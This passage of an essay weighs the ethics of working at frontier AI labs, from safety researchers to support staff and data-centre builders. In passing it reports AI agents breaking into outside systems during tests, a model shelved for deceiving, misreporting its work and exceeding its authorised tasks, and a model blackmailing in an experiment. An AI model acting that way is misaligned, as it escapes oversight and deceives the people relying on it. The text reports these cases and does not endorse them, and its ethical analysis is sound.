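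Researchers also have a reason to distrust the estimate. If ten researchers each consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 25% chance of wrongly thinking it helpful, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is worst when one person can do the damage alone, such as by publishing a dangerous technique. A researcher who takes a job at a lab can't release a model alone, so the curse applies less directly to him. Still, the people inside a lab are mostly those whose estimates favoured joining, and their salaries and shares depend on their working there.

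A person in his position should at least test the estimate on informed people who have nothing to gain from his answer, and decide beforehand what evidence would make him stop. Publishing the estimate helps because others can challenge it. A sceptic who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe will find this excessive, since the researcher's worst possible mistake would then be much less harmful.

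### What professional codes require

Engineers and doctors have long had codes of conduct, and computing professionals have them too. The best known in computing is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018). It tells computing professionals to avoid harm, to consider carefully how their decisions could affect people, and to undo or reduce any harm they cause by accident. The code says they must also report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle, but they should assess the situation first because misguided reports can also do damage.

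Some of the code's rules fit frontier AI closely. It requires "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often while the system is in use, or not deploy it. Where harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. Leaders have a heightened responsibility, and the code counts anyone with influence over others as a leader, which would include many senior researchers with no formal title. Employees may not excuse themselves by saying they followed instructions, because their own ethical judgement should be the final guide to whether they work on an assignment.

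But the code gives no figure for how much risk is too much, and doesn't discuss what to do when a rival may build the same system less carefully. Its rule on unpredictable systems covers deployment and use, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The duty to report would still apply to an engineer who foresaw the break-in, but that duty doesn't settle whether she should have made the agents better at hacking, or whether speeding up the whole field is a harm.

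She has to answer those questions according to her own view of the risk. If she thinks building ever stronger models is gravely wrong, she should stop doing work that speeds it up, because reporting faults is not enough. If she justifies her work on the grounds that her employer is the most careful lab, she should regularly check whether that is still true, including by reading safety results that her job doesn't require her to read. She should also keep methods private when publishing them would help reckless competitors. If she thinks only ordinary harms are likely, her only professional obligation may be to follow the code conscientiously.

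Nobody can make a capabilities researcher follow ACM's code of ethics. The complaints procedure in ACM's *Code of Ethics Enforcement Procedures* covers only members, and a researcher doesn't need to be a member to work at a lab. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the writing of the 2018 code, said that ACM had occasionally disciplined or expelled members under the previous code, but that it now prefers to talk to people and help them put things right. Unlike doctors, capabilities researchers don't have a licence that they could lose for seriously breaking their profession's rules.

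## Does doing safety work justify joining a frontier lab?

Some people who think a frontier lab may be doing harm take a job there to reduce that harm. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that some lab jobs might be among the best for reducing risk. Critics reply that safety staff mostly help the labs carry on.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, and he published an unusually candid account of his decision. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he led a team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. At Anthropic he would help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave.

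In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith starts from beliefs that most people would take as reasons not to join. He sees a double-digit percentage chance of disaster, thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AI systems do the safety research. People would struggle to check that research, and the systems might be working against them.

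He nevertheless thinks that the good Anthropic does outweighs what it adds to the race and to risky deployment. As a leading lab, it can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish the results, set an example for other labs, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he admits that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of assuming that the company will do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

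Anthropic's record on regulation has since given more reason for doubt. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only by proving to a single federal court that a risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. This is one critic's reading of a leaked text, and the White House would keep some other powers. Still, if his reading is right, Anthropic was trying to make it harder to enforce the kind of halt that Carlsmith wants.

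The last step in Carlsmith's reasoning makes his choice depend less on his opinion of Anthropic. He thinks that even if the company did more harm than good, working there could be right for someone whose own work did enough good. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

It is uncertain how much good his own job would do. He accepts that most of the danger from AI with goals of its own probably comes from models that disobey their instructions, and a better constitution does little about a model that ignores it. But he argues that a model could also do great damage by obeying badly chosen instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he wished for. The constitution may also affect how easily people can misuse the model. These are good reasons to want someone careful in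 the job, but they don't show that the job lowers the risk by much.

### A good effect and a permissible act

Carlsmith separates whether taking a job has good effects from whether it is permissible. To assess the effects, he starts from the rule of thumb that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab of 5,000 people raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an average of two in a million per employee. If a safety researcher adds that much by helping the lab to function, but her research lowers the chance by five in a million, she does good on balance even though the lab does harm. She should be suspicious of this result, because every applicant can imagine being an exception to the rule of thumb.

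Good effects may still not justify joining a lab. Suppose a gang is going to commit burglaries whatever happens, and a man joins as its lookout so that he can persuade the others to leave their guns at home. He may well save a life, but he is taking part in the burglaries. A doctor who treats people the gang has injured also saves lives, but without taking part.

Safety jobs at a lab range between these two. A researcher who studies released models and publishes what she finds is more like the doctor. A tester whose approval the lab needs before it can release a model is more like the lookout. She is also best placed to stop a bad release, so the jobs with the most power to reduce harm tend to involve a person most deeply in it.

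A safety tester fares fairly well under the accounts of complicity. Catholic theologians would probably call her a material cooperator, since she doesn't share the purpose she objects to, and preventing a catastrophe is a far weightier reason to cooperate than a salary. She also meets Gardner's condition that a person can cite the harm she prevents only if she took the job to prevent it. Kutz would judge her more strictly if she sees her job as doing her part to get models released.

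Carlsmith mentions that the decision theorists' point about people who reason alike may apply here too. One worried researcher may make a lab safer, but if all worried researchers join, few independent experts remain to criticise it. He doesn't try to settle this question or whether joining is permissible. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some safety researchers he knows, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to work where they do. He concludes that if this intuition is reliable, showing that a company is harmful isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

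That conclusion seems right, but an intuition about people one knows and is about to work with is not strong support for it. The conclusion is also limited, because each applicant still has to show that her job is one of the exceptions. How hard that is depends on her view of the risk. Someone who thinks the lab is wrongly exposing everyone to a 10% chance of death needs a very good defence for working there, while a sceptic who expects only ordinary harms can treat the job much like safety work at a car maker, which needs no special defence.

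### When safety research makes a better product

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that methods for inspecting and controlling models also help engineers build and sell more useful ones. The best evidence for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly.

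Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted to teach systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred an RLHF-trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The RLHF model also made things up about half as often when working from a supplied text. Later that year, RLHF helped turn a model that continued text into ChatGPT, which brought the industry large numbers of users and heavy investment.

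RLHF made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Nobody can rerun history without it to find out which effect mattered more. A commercial team would probably have found something similar before long, since anyone selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions. If so, the safety researchers brought both the boom and the better behaviour forward, perhaps by a year or two.

RLHF rewards answers that people like, so a model more capable than its judges might earn high scores by fooling them. RLHF was commercially useful immediately, but it remains unproven as a way to control superintelligence, the danger those researchers feared most.

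The case against other kinds of safety research is more speculative. Some critics fear that studying the inner workings of models will suggest more efficient designs, or that engineers will use tests of dangerous abilities as targets for improving their models. Ellen adds that people who hear about a risky ability may be inspired to build it. These outcomes are possible, but these critics don't point to a case as large or as clear as RLHF. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have been too anxious about speeding up AI progress, though he sees arguments on both sides.

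Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that the science of steering models can have "some commercial benefits". He added that competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own, and that only legislation can solve this (the passage is reproduced on Glenn Lockwood's website). If he is right, labs will fund the safety research that improves their products whether or not altruists join them. An applicant who wants to prevent a catastrophe then adds the most by doing safety work that doesn't improve the product, which is also the work most likely to lose its funding.

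Ellen's broadest argument is that no general safety method can keep up while engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. He may be right, but this is a prediction, and it applies to safety research outside the labs too. If all safety research is futile, the main reason left to avoid doing it at a lab in particular is that the lab benefits from appearing careful.

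### What the company gains and other organisations lose

Ellen calls that benefit safety-washing. He thinks that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Cigarette makers did something similar with filtered and "light" cigarettes, which many smokers took to be safer. The new cigarettes turned out to be about as deadly as the old ones, but some people switched to them instead of quitting, so a chemist who worked in good faith on a better filter helped keep people smoking.

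One commenter on Ellen's post replies that if a worried researcher turns the job down, a less skilled and less worried person will take it, so the lab will still get most of the good publicity but have one fewer employee who cares about the danger. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy, another reader asks whether Ellen would prefer that nobody at the labs worked on safety.

Ellen argues that whether safety work justifies joining a frontier lab depends on what counts as safety work. He would welcome it if labs specified the conditions in which each system could operate safely, as makers of other machines do. But he thinks they would rather sell general-purpose systems and rely on safety researchers to find a fix later. An applicant who rejects the rest of his view can still ask whether the team she would join can restrict what the lab builds and sells. Ellen's objection is much stronger if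 the team can only refine products that others have already decided to release.

An employee's reputation can also make a company look better than it is. Carlsmith admits that his decision to join Anthropic is partly an endorsement, because he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. To limit the endorsement, he lists his disagreements with the company. He is much more worried than the typical Anthropic employee that AI will turn against people, he might have pushed harder for regulation, and he criticises the secret agreements, since abandoned, that stopped former staff from disparaging the company. Carlsmith would have to keep repeating these disagreements in public to reach people who haven't read his essay, such as a politician who hears only that someone known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic.

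Incentives can affect the research itself. Ellen warns that managers can order safety researchers to do product work, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for researchers' judgement. He repeats a rumour that such a reassignment happened at Google DeepMind, but says he couldn't confirm it. Another critic, who advises software engineers never to work at a frontier lab, thinks the labs favour safety research that enables or excuses building larger models and neglect the hard problems.

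Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a farewell message that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). He was in a good position to know, but his remark includes no example of research that the company dropped or distorted.

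The usual reply is that safety staff may also change what the company believes by repeatedly explaining the danger to their colleagues. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people at AI developers are more concerned about extinction the more senior they are (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Perhaps safety staff persuaded some of their seniors. But Anthropic's founders were worried before they hired anyone, and they still build more powerful models.

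Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He agrees that they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and that some of them would be more useful elsewhere. He is willing to add to this concentration because he thinks Anthropic is the best place for his particular task. Independent organisations also produce important work. The non-profit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, which the labs later adopted.

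How much an applicant's choice matters depends on which employers are short of staff. Suppose a lab has ten safety vacancies and a hundred good applicants, while an independent testing organisation has ten vacancies and finds only eight suitable people. At the lab she would displace someone nearly as good, but at the testing organisation she would fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. But if the organisation has money for only eight posts, the lab may be her only chance to do the work full time.

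Safety researchers have often preferred to work at the labs because only the labs have the newest models and enough computing power, but that advantage is shrinking. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, offices and tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The agreement excludes some secrets, such as the models' internal designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Outsiders can now do some of the work that once required a job at a lab, but the labs still decide what outsiders can see and publish.

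### Have safety staff changed what labs do?

The clearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing.

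In this case safety testing evidently changed a release. But customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work either, so the case doesn't show that safety staff could have stopped a dangerous model that customers wanted. The interruption was also short. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists among that week's new models. If OpenAI had fixed the faults by then, the tests served their purpose. That would be less reassuring to someone who thinks the greatest danger comes from building ever more capable models.

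Employees have also pressured the labs collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause some training, partly in response. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because the two labs' own models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough to pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released by then. The letter is also weak evidence for taking a safety job in particular, because capabilities engineers could sign it too.

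Other safety staff have had less success. Two key members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in 2024. They said the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the danger, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times reports that they had raised concerns internally about possible new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. We can't tell from these accounts who is right, but either way, a researcher who joins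 a lab to keep outsiders informed should expect that she may be fired for it.

Safety research can also affect decisions outside the company. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model in an invented scenario resorted to blackmail. A member of the company's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that would make the danger feel real to people who had never thought about it. Work like this can be useful even if the lab's managers ignore it, as long as they let the researchers publish.

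### When the justification holds, and who checks

The justification is strongest for someone with a specific task that reduces a risk she can name. One example is designing a test that catches models hiding their abilities, especially if a bad result can delay a release. Being on a team with "safety" in its name is not enough. Before she accepts, she can ask her future manager when the team's findings last delayed something, and what happened afterwards.

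She also needs freedom to speak. Carlsmith negotiated this before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may otherwise write what he likes about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says that losing the ability to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

Others at Anthropic have spoken bluntly while keeping their jobs. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one, Nolan reports. This suggests that safety staff there can say alarming things about AI in general, though it doesn't show that they could reveal a confidential test result.

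Readiness to leave depends partly on money. Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, although he decided to accept shares in the company. He says he would leave if he could do better work elsewhere, if he couldn't write freely, or if he came to think that joining had been a mistake. He gives no dates or thresholds, which is understandable when the next year is so uncertain, but vague conditions are easy to reinterpret once a person has a comfortable job and colleagues he likes.

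No one has the job of checking whether these conditions still hold. Her manager works for the company she hopes to restrain, and her colleagues are under the same pressures. METR's staff examine the company's systems, not an employee's reasons for staying. So she has to judge her own case, after months or years in which the job may have changed her views.

Carlsmith's essay partly addresses this problem, because anyone can compare his conduct with what he wrote before he started. A less prominent researcher could write down her task, the limits on what she may say, and the findings that would make her resign. She could then give the list to a friend outside the industry and review it with the friend every six months. If one of those findings turns up and she offers a new reason to stay, the friend should be skeptical of it.

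## What do finance, sales, legal and operations staff owe?

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can argue that her work makes a catastrophe less likely. Her colleagues in finance, sales, legal and operations can rarely make that argument, but they also don't build anything dangerous. People disagree about which of these facts matters more.

On a lenient view, support staff have light duties because many decisions by other people come between, say, paying an invoice and any harm from a dangerous model. Their work is much the same at a lab as at an insurance company. The lab could also replace most of them within weeks, so an accountant who resigned in protest would cause little more than inconvenience.

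80,000 Hours takes a stricter view. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs speed up progress towards transformative AI, including those that promote products, attract investors or make the company more successful. Its advice to avoid most lab jobs unless one trusts the leadership therefore covers marketing, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. People in these jobs help the lab with everything it does, and have no specific reduction in risk to weigh against that.

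The strict view is right that most support staff lack the safety researcher's excuse, but how good an excuse someone needs depends on how much they contribute. A surgeon who performs a reckless operation has far more to answer for than the receptionist who booked it. 80,000 Hours also addresses its advice to people who want to reduce the risk from AI and could probably do so elsewhere. That gives them a good reason to choose another employer, but it doesn't show that a payroll clerk with no such ambition is doing something seriously wrong.

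80,000 Hours also distinguishes between non-research jobs. It guesses that someone in operations who helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company is often doing good. It also thinks that protecting powerful models from theft is useful at any lab, but that communications work is useful only at a responsible one.

### Jobs that the label hides

"Support staff" includes both cooks and the people who negotiate ten-billion-dollar investments. Some of them can change how fast the company moves or which rules it has to follow.

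A fundraiser has the most effect when a lack of money limits the lab. Another billion dollars may matter even to a lab with large reserves. Anthropic reportedly had about $210 billion in cash after its share sale, enough to pay for more than eleven years of computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. But by one count its long-term commitments come to more than four times that amount, and it could hardly have signed them without expecting large revenues or more money from investors.

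Recruiters can matter more than some of the researchers they hire. Suppose a recruiter brings in twenty capabilities researchers a year, that fifteen of them would otherwise have gone to rival labs, and that her colleagues would have persuaded four of the other five to join. She then adds one researcher a year to the field, or five after five years if they all stay. A less persuasive recruiter may add nobody. But recruiters who persuade scarce researchers to take jobs they would otherwise have turned down can't easily defend themselves by saying they only fill vacancies.

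Lobbyists can affect every lab at once. 80,000 Hours credits AI companies with helping to bring about an American executive order on safe AI, though it warns of a conflict of interest when companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. A lobbyist may do more harm than most engineers by delaying a good safety law for a year, or more good than most safety researchers by helping to pass it. Her duties therefore depend mainly on what she lobbies for. Communications staff have similar power over public opinion. If they play down the danger, voters and politicians can't make an informed choice about it.

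Finance and legal departments contain both kinds of job. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but reportedly didn't give the team access to it. Executives presumably decide whether to keep a promise like that. The finance staff who plan the budget can see whether the company is keeping it, but a clerk who pays travel expenses can't. A lawyer who advises on whether a release is legal may be able to delay it, unlike a lawyer who negotiates office leases.

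### A fundraiser and a payroll clerk

The five questions about complicity give quite different answers for two people who might both work in the finance department.

| Question | Fundraiser | Payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| How central is the contribution? | Very, if the lab's next purchase depends on the money | The lab needs a payroll, but an outside firm could run it |
| How much does she know? | What the money will buy, and the risks the company discloses to investors | Salaries, headcount and whatever is public |
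| Does she share the aim? | Usually, since her job is to make investors want the lab to grow | She can do the job well without caring what the lab builds |
| How free is she to refuse? | Probably very, with savings and other offers | Often less, though other employers need payroll clerks too |
| How much can she change? | She can tell investors about the risks and report their concerns to executives | Very little, beyond questioning payments that look wrong |

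The clerk's freedom to leave depends a good deal on where she works. If nearly all of Anthropic's employees really hold shares worth more than a million dollars, a clerk there may be able to leave more easily than an engineer at a struggling start-up. A clerk who has no shares and supports a family would find it harder to leave.

Suppose both women think the lab is wrongly exposing everyone to a 1% risk of death, and both reject the race defence. The fundraiser should stop raising money for more powerful models, because that work directly serves what she thinks is wrong. The clerk has a weaker reason to leave. She can reasonably take time to find another job, and a serious loss of income would excuse her staying longer. If they instead think their lab makes the world safer by competing, the fundraiser has the better claim to be doing good, provided she is right about the lab. A sceptic who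 expects only ordinary harms can treat either job like its equivalent at any software company.

### "I would do the same for anyone"

Many support staff would say that they provide a neutral service, because they would do the same work for any employer and don't control what the employer does with it. Courts have had to decide when this defence holds, because criminals also use banks, taxis and telephones.

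In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and didn't do enough to stop it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023). The law required knowing and substantial assistance, which the Court took to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrong. The Court reasoned that without such a limit, a shopkeeper could be liable for any misuse of his goods, and a postal worker for the letters she delivered.

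Courts often consider the knowledge and assistance requirements together. The less a person has helped, the more she must have known before a court will hold her liable. If her help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more easily infer that she took part knowingly.

The judges contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, whose partner, Bernard Welch, was a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. Hamilton wasn't there, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing. But she kept the books for Welch's "business" and helped him sell what he stole. In 1983 a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, because she had knowingly helped with the burglaries and violence was a foreseeable risk of them. Bookkeeping is as ordinary a job as any at a lab, but Hamilton's own records showed that something was wrong, since they listed payments from customers and none to suppliers.

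By this standard, a payroll clerk at a lab is like the postal worker. She helps only a little, so she would have to know a lot about a particular wrong to be an accomplice to it. A fundraiser helps much more and could be an accomplice while knowing less. The US Supreme Court also required that a helper assist a specific wrongful act, not just an enterprise in general, so the legal test is narrower than the moral question about building dangerous AI.

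The comparison with the platforms also understates some employees' responsibility. The platforms dealt with ISIS at arm's length, much as they dealt with billions of other users, whereas a sales director works full time for one company and wants it to grow. The neutral-service defence is more convincing from a caterer who supplies forty offices, including a lab's.

### What two German cases add

In two cases about concentration camps, German judges have examined more closely when everyday work becomes aid to a crime. Only their rule about what a helper knows, and what her help is for, is useful here. The courts dealt with mass murder that the defendants knew about, whereas a frontier lab is a lawful business, and informed people dispute how dangerous its work is. The cases are not evidence about the character or guilt of people who work there.

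Oskar Gröning, remembered as the bookkeeper of Auschwitz, sorted and recorded the money that the SS took from deported Jews, and carried it to Berlin. He also stood armed guard over the victims' luggage on at least three days in 1944 as trains arrived from Hungary. BGH's *Beihilfe zum Mord durch Dienst im Konzentrationslager Auschwitz* (2016), a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, upheld his four-year sentence as an accessory to 300,000 murders. The judges held him responsible even for murders on days when he wasn't at the trains, because Nazi leaders could order the killings knowing that obedient staff filled every post, and Gröning knew what his service made possible. His armed duties were part of the court's reasoning, so the case doesn't show that bookkeeping alone would have been enough to convict him.

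Irmgard Furchner did only clerical work at the Stutthof concentration camp, where she was the sole shorthand typist at headquarters from June 1943 to April 1945, when she was 18 and 19. In 2022 a court gave her a suspended two-year juvenile sentence as an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders, according to the Federal Court of Justice's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024). DW (2024) reported that her lawyer appealed, arguing that she hadn't known she was part of a murderous system and saw her job as normal secretarial work. The appeal failed. Nobody could prove which letters she had typed, but the judges accepted that she had handled most of the commandant's official correspondence, which the killings depended on, and that she knew prisoners were being murdered.

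The BGH (2024) rejected the appeal and set out when ordinary work counts as aid. If the main offender aims only at a crime and the helper knows this, her work always counts. If his activity also has lawful parts and she helps only with those, her work doesn't count, because it would be useful to him even without the crime. If she merely thinks he might misuse her help, it usually doesn't count, because she may trust that he won't. It does count if she recognises a very high risk that he will and he is plainly inclined to commit the crime. Furchner may have typed some letters ordering harmless goods, but this didn't excuse her, because the camp's whole operation was criminal and she knew it.

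The part of the rule about lawful activities suggests a test for jobs at a lab. Suppose the lab stopped training more powerful models and only maintained and sold the ones it had. It would still need payroll staff, canteen workers, tax accountants and people to answer customers' questions, but not people to raise tens of billions of dollars for the next generation of computers or design the next training run. If building ever stronger models is wrong, the jobs the lab would no longer need are most clearly tied to that wrong.

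The test doesn't settle every case. The payroll clerk also pays the researchers who train the next model, and sales of existing products help fund it. But the test explains why a recruiter who hires customer-support staff is in a different position from one who hires capabilities researchers, even if they have the same job title.

A worried employee will find it harder to rely on the part of the rule about mere suspicion. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar may not know whether the customer is a burglar, but a fundraiser at a lab knows that the lab will use the money to train a stronger model, and is unsure only whether this will end in disaster. If the wrong is exposing people to the risk, she already knows that the lab is doing it. She can still doubt whether the risk is real or justified, but she can't claim not to know what her work is for.

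### Duties that nearly everyone has

One duty that applies to almost every support job, whatever the size of the risk, is not to mislead people. A press officer who has read a worrying test report shouldn't call the model safe, and a salesperson shouldn't tell a hospital that a product is more reliable than it is. 80,000 Hours has heard of labs suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. An honest suggestion is fine, but a recruiter who lets an applicant believe that a capabilities job is safety work has deceived her about something she plainly cares about.

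Support staff should also refuse to help silence others. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Someone has to draft such an agreement, present it to the person leaving and administer the shares that depend on it. These people can see that the company is paying for silence without knowing anything about AI. A lawyer may protect a lab's legitimate secrets, such as customers' data and techniques that criminals could use, but she shouldn't help to hide a danger from the people who face it.

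Finally, each person should find out what her work serves, and the more her job helps the lab, the more effort she should make. A fundraiser should know what the money will buy, read the lab's published safety reports and ask someone outside the company what the reports leave out. A payroll clerk can do enough in an evening or two, but she should also pay attention to her own records. If several safety researchers leave in the same month and each receives a payment on condition of silence, she should ask why.

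## What do the people who build and run data centres owe?

Unlike a frontier lab's payroll clerks, the electricians and pipefitters who build its data centres usually work for contractors rather than the lab, and many leave for another site before anyone trains a model in the finished building. In the United States their unions have nonetheless become useful political allies of the AI industry, and the labour movement is now divided over it.

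### The unions and their critics

The unions' main reason is work. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, gives union officials' estimates that data centres take up at least 40% of members' hours in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half at the Washington branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that took on no apprentices for four years is now assembling a class of more than 200. Electricians have "benefited enormously" from the boom, according to Arnet (2026), in *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*

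The unions have defended this work in politics. They opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy, and an attempt to end a tax exemption in Virginia. They also repeat the industry's argument that America is in a race with China. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building-trades council, says that when a company proposes a data centre, towns should ask for better plans or money for schools rather than simply refuse.

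Opponents answer that the jobs soon end. A finished data centre may need only a few dozen staff, and AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* adds that travelling electricians often fill the best-paid construction jobs. Residents worry about water, noise and their electricity bills. Other workers fear that the models running in these buildings will replace them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides, and cites polls in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium that month.

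Whether electricians should care about programmers' jobs depends on what they think a union is for. Arnet contrasts unions that look after their own members' pay and conditions with unions that support wider causes, or that treat all wage-earners as part of one struggle. He doubts anyone could blame electricians for a little schadenfreude, since white-collar workers did not always help when machines threatened manual trades. But the purpose of a union matters much less if AI might kill everyone, because even a union that cared only about its own members would have a reason to worry.

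Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, has a different defence. He told Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". This replaceability argument is weaker for a whole union than for a single worker, because a union is harder to replace. Levy cites a contractors' association's guess that about a third of data centre labour is unionised, as in other commercial construction. The IBEW itself calls the shortage of electricians a "life or death" matter for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

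Suppose union members do a third of the work on a site, they all refuse to do it, and the contractor can replace only half of them. The site then has five-sixths of the labour it needs, and a job that should take 12 months takes more than 14. If one of a thousand workers refuses and nobody replaces him, the delay is about nine hours. So McManus may be right that the buildings would go up anyway, but the unions could probably affect when they go up and on what terms.

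### Harm to the neighbours and harm from the models

Most of the public argument is about harms near the site, and builders are much closer to these than to anything a model later does. For example, 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that connects 13 states, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. The people who design and install a site's grid connection can make this more or less likely.

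People who build and run data centres have familiar duties that don't depend on what they believe about superintelligence or the risk of extinction. An electrician should refuse to connect generators if he knows the owner has no permit to run them, just as he should at a factory. A designer choosing between cooling systems should find out how much water the area can spare.

Bair's advice to bargain also makes sense for local harms. A company can pay for quieter fans or a new water main, and a town may reasonably decide that the trade is worth it. But the town can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else, and a grant to its schools doesn't compensate people on other continents. A union that has won good terms for the neighbours still hasn't dealt with the complaint about extinction.

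### Does the need for computing power make its suppliers central?

Supplying computing power is a central contribution to a frontier lab's work, at least when the lab is waiting for it. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but need alone doesn't make a contribution central. A lab also needs drinking water, and it would be odd to call the waterworks central. Computing power is different because it is scarce and the labs want more of it largely to build and sell stronger models.

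It doesn't follow that everyone who helps to supply it is central. Hundreds of people share the work on a site, and others decide who will use it. Sometimes the lab is also waiting for power rather than for the building. According to 404 Media, a new data centre can be running within a year, while the energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade. If a finished building would stand idle until the grid could serve it, finishing it two months late wouldn't delay any model, and the people who build power plants may matter more than those who build the data centre.

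Many data centres also serve thousands of customers, so a technician who maintains shared storage may be helping a hospital, a bank and a frontier lab at once. As with support staff, it helps to ask whether the work would still exist if labs stopped training stronger models. A general-purpose data centre would still have customers, but a campus designed to train one lab's next model might never open. National unions have already negotiated a labour agreement for a more dedicated site, the Stargate campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI.

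People who build data centres for general use have a weaker connection to frontier models, but they still have one. Suppose a cloud company moves the hospital records it stores into a new building and rents the old one to an AI lab. The people who built the new building have helped the lab expand, though no model will ever run in it. They have also helped the hospital, and they could hardly have known about the move. It would be unreasonable to expect an electrician to trace such effects, but the executive who planned the move already knows about them.

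### From the electrician to the chip executive

The people who supply computing power differ at least as much as the staff of a lab's finance department.

| Job | Influence on local harms | Connection to frontier models | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
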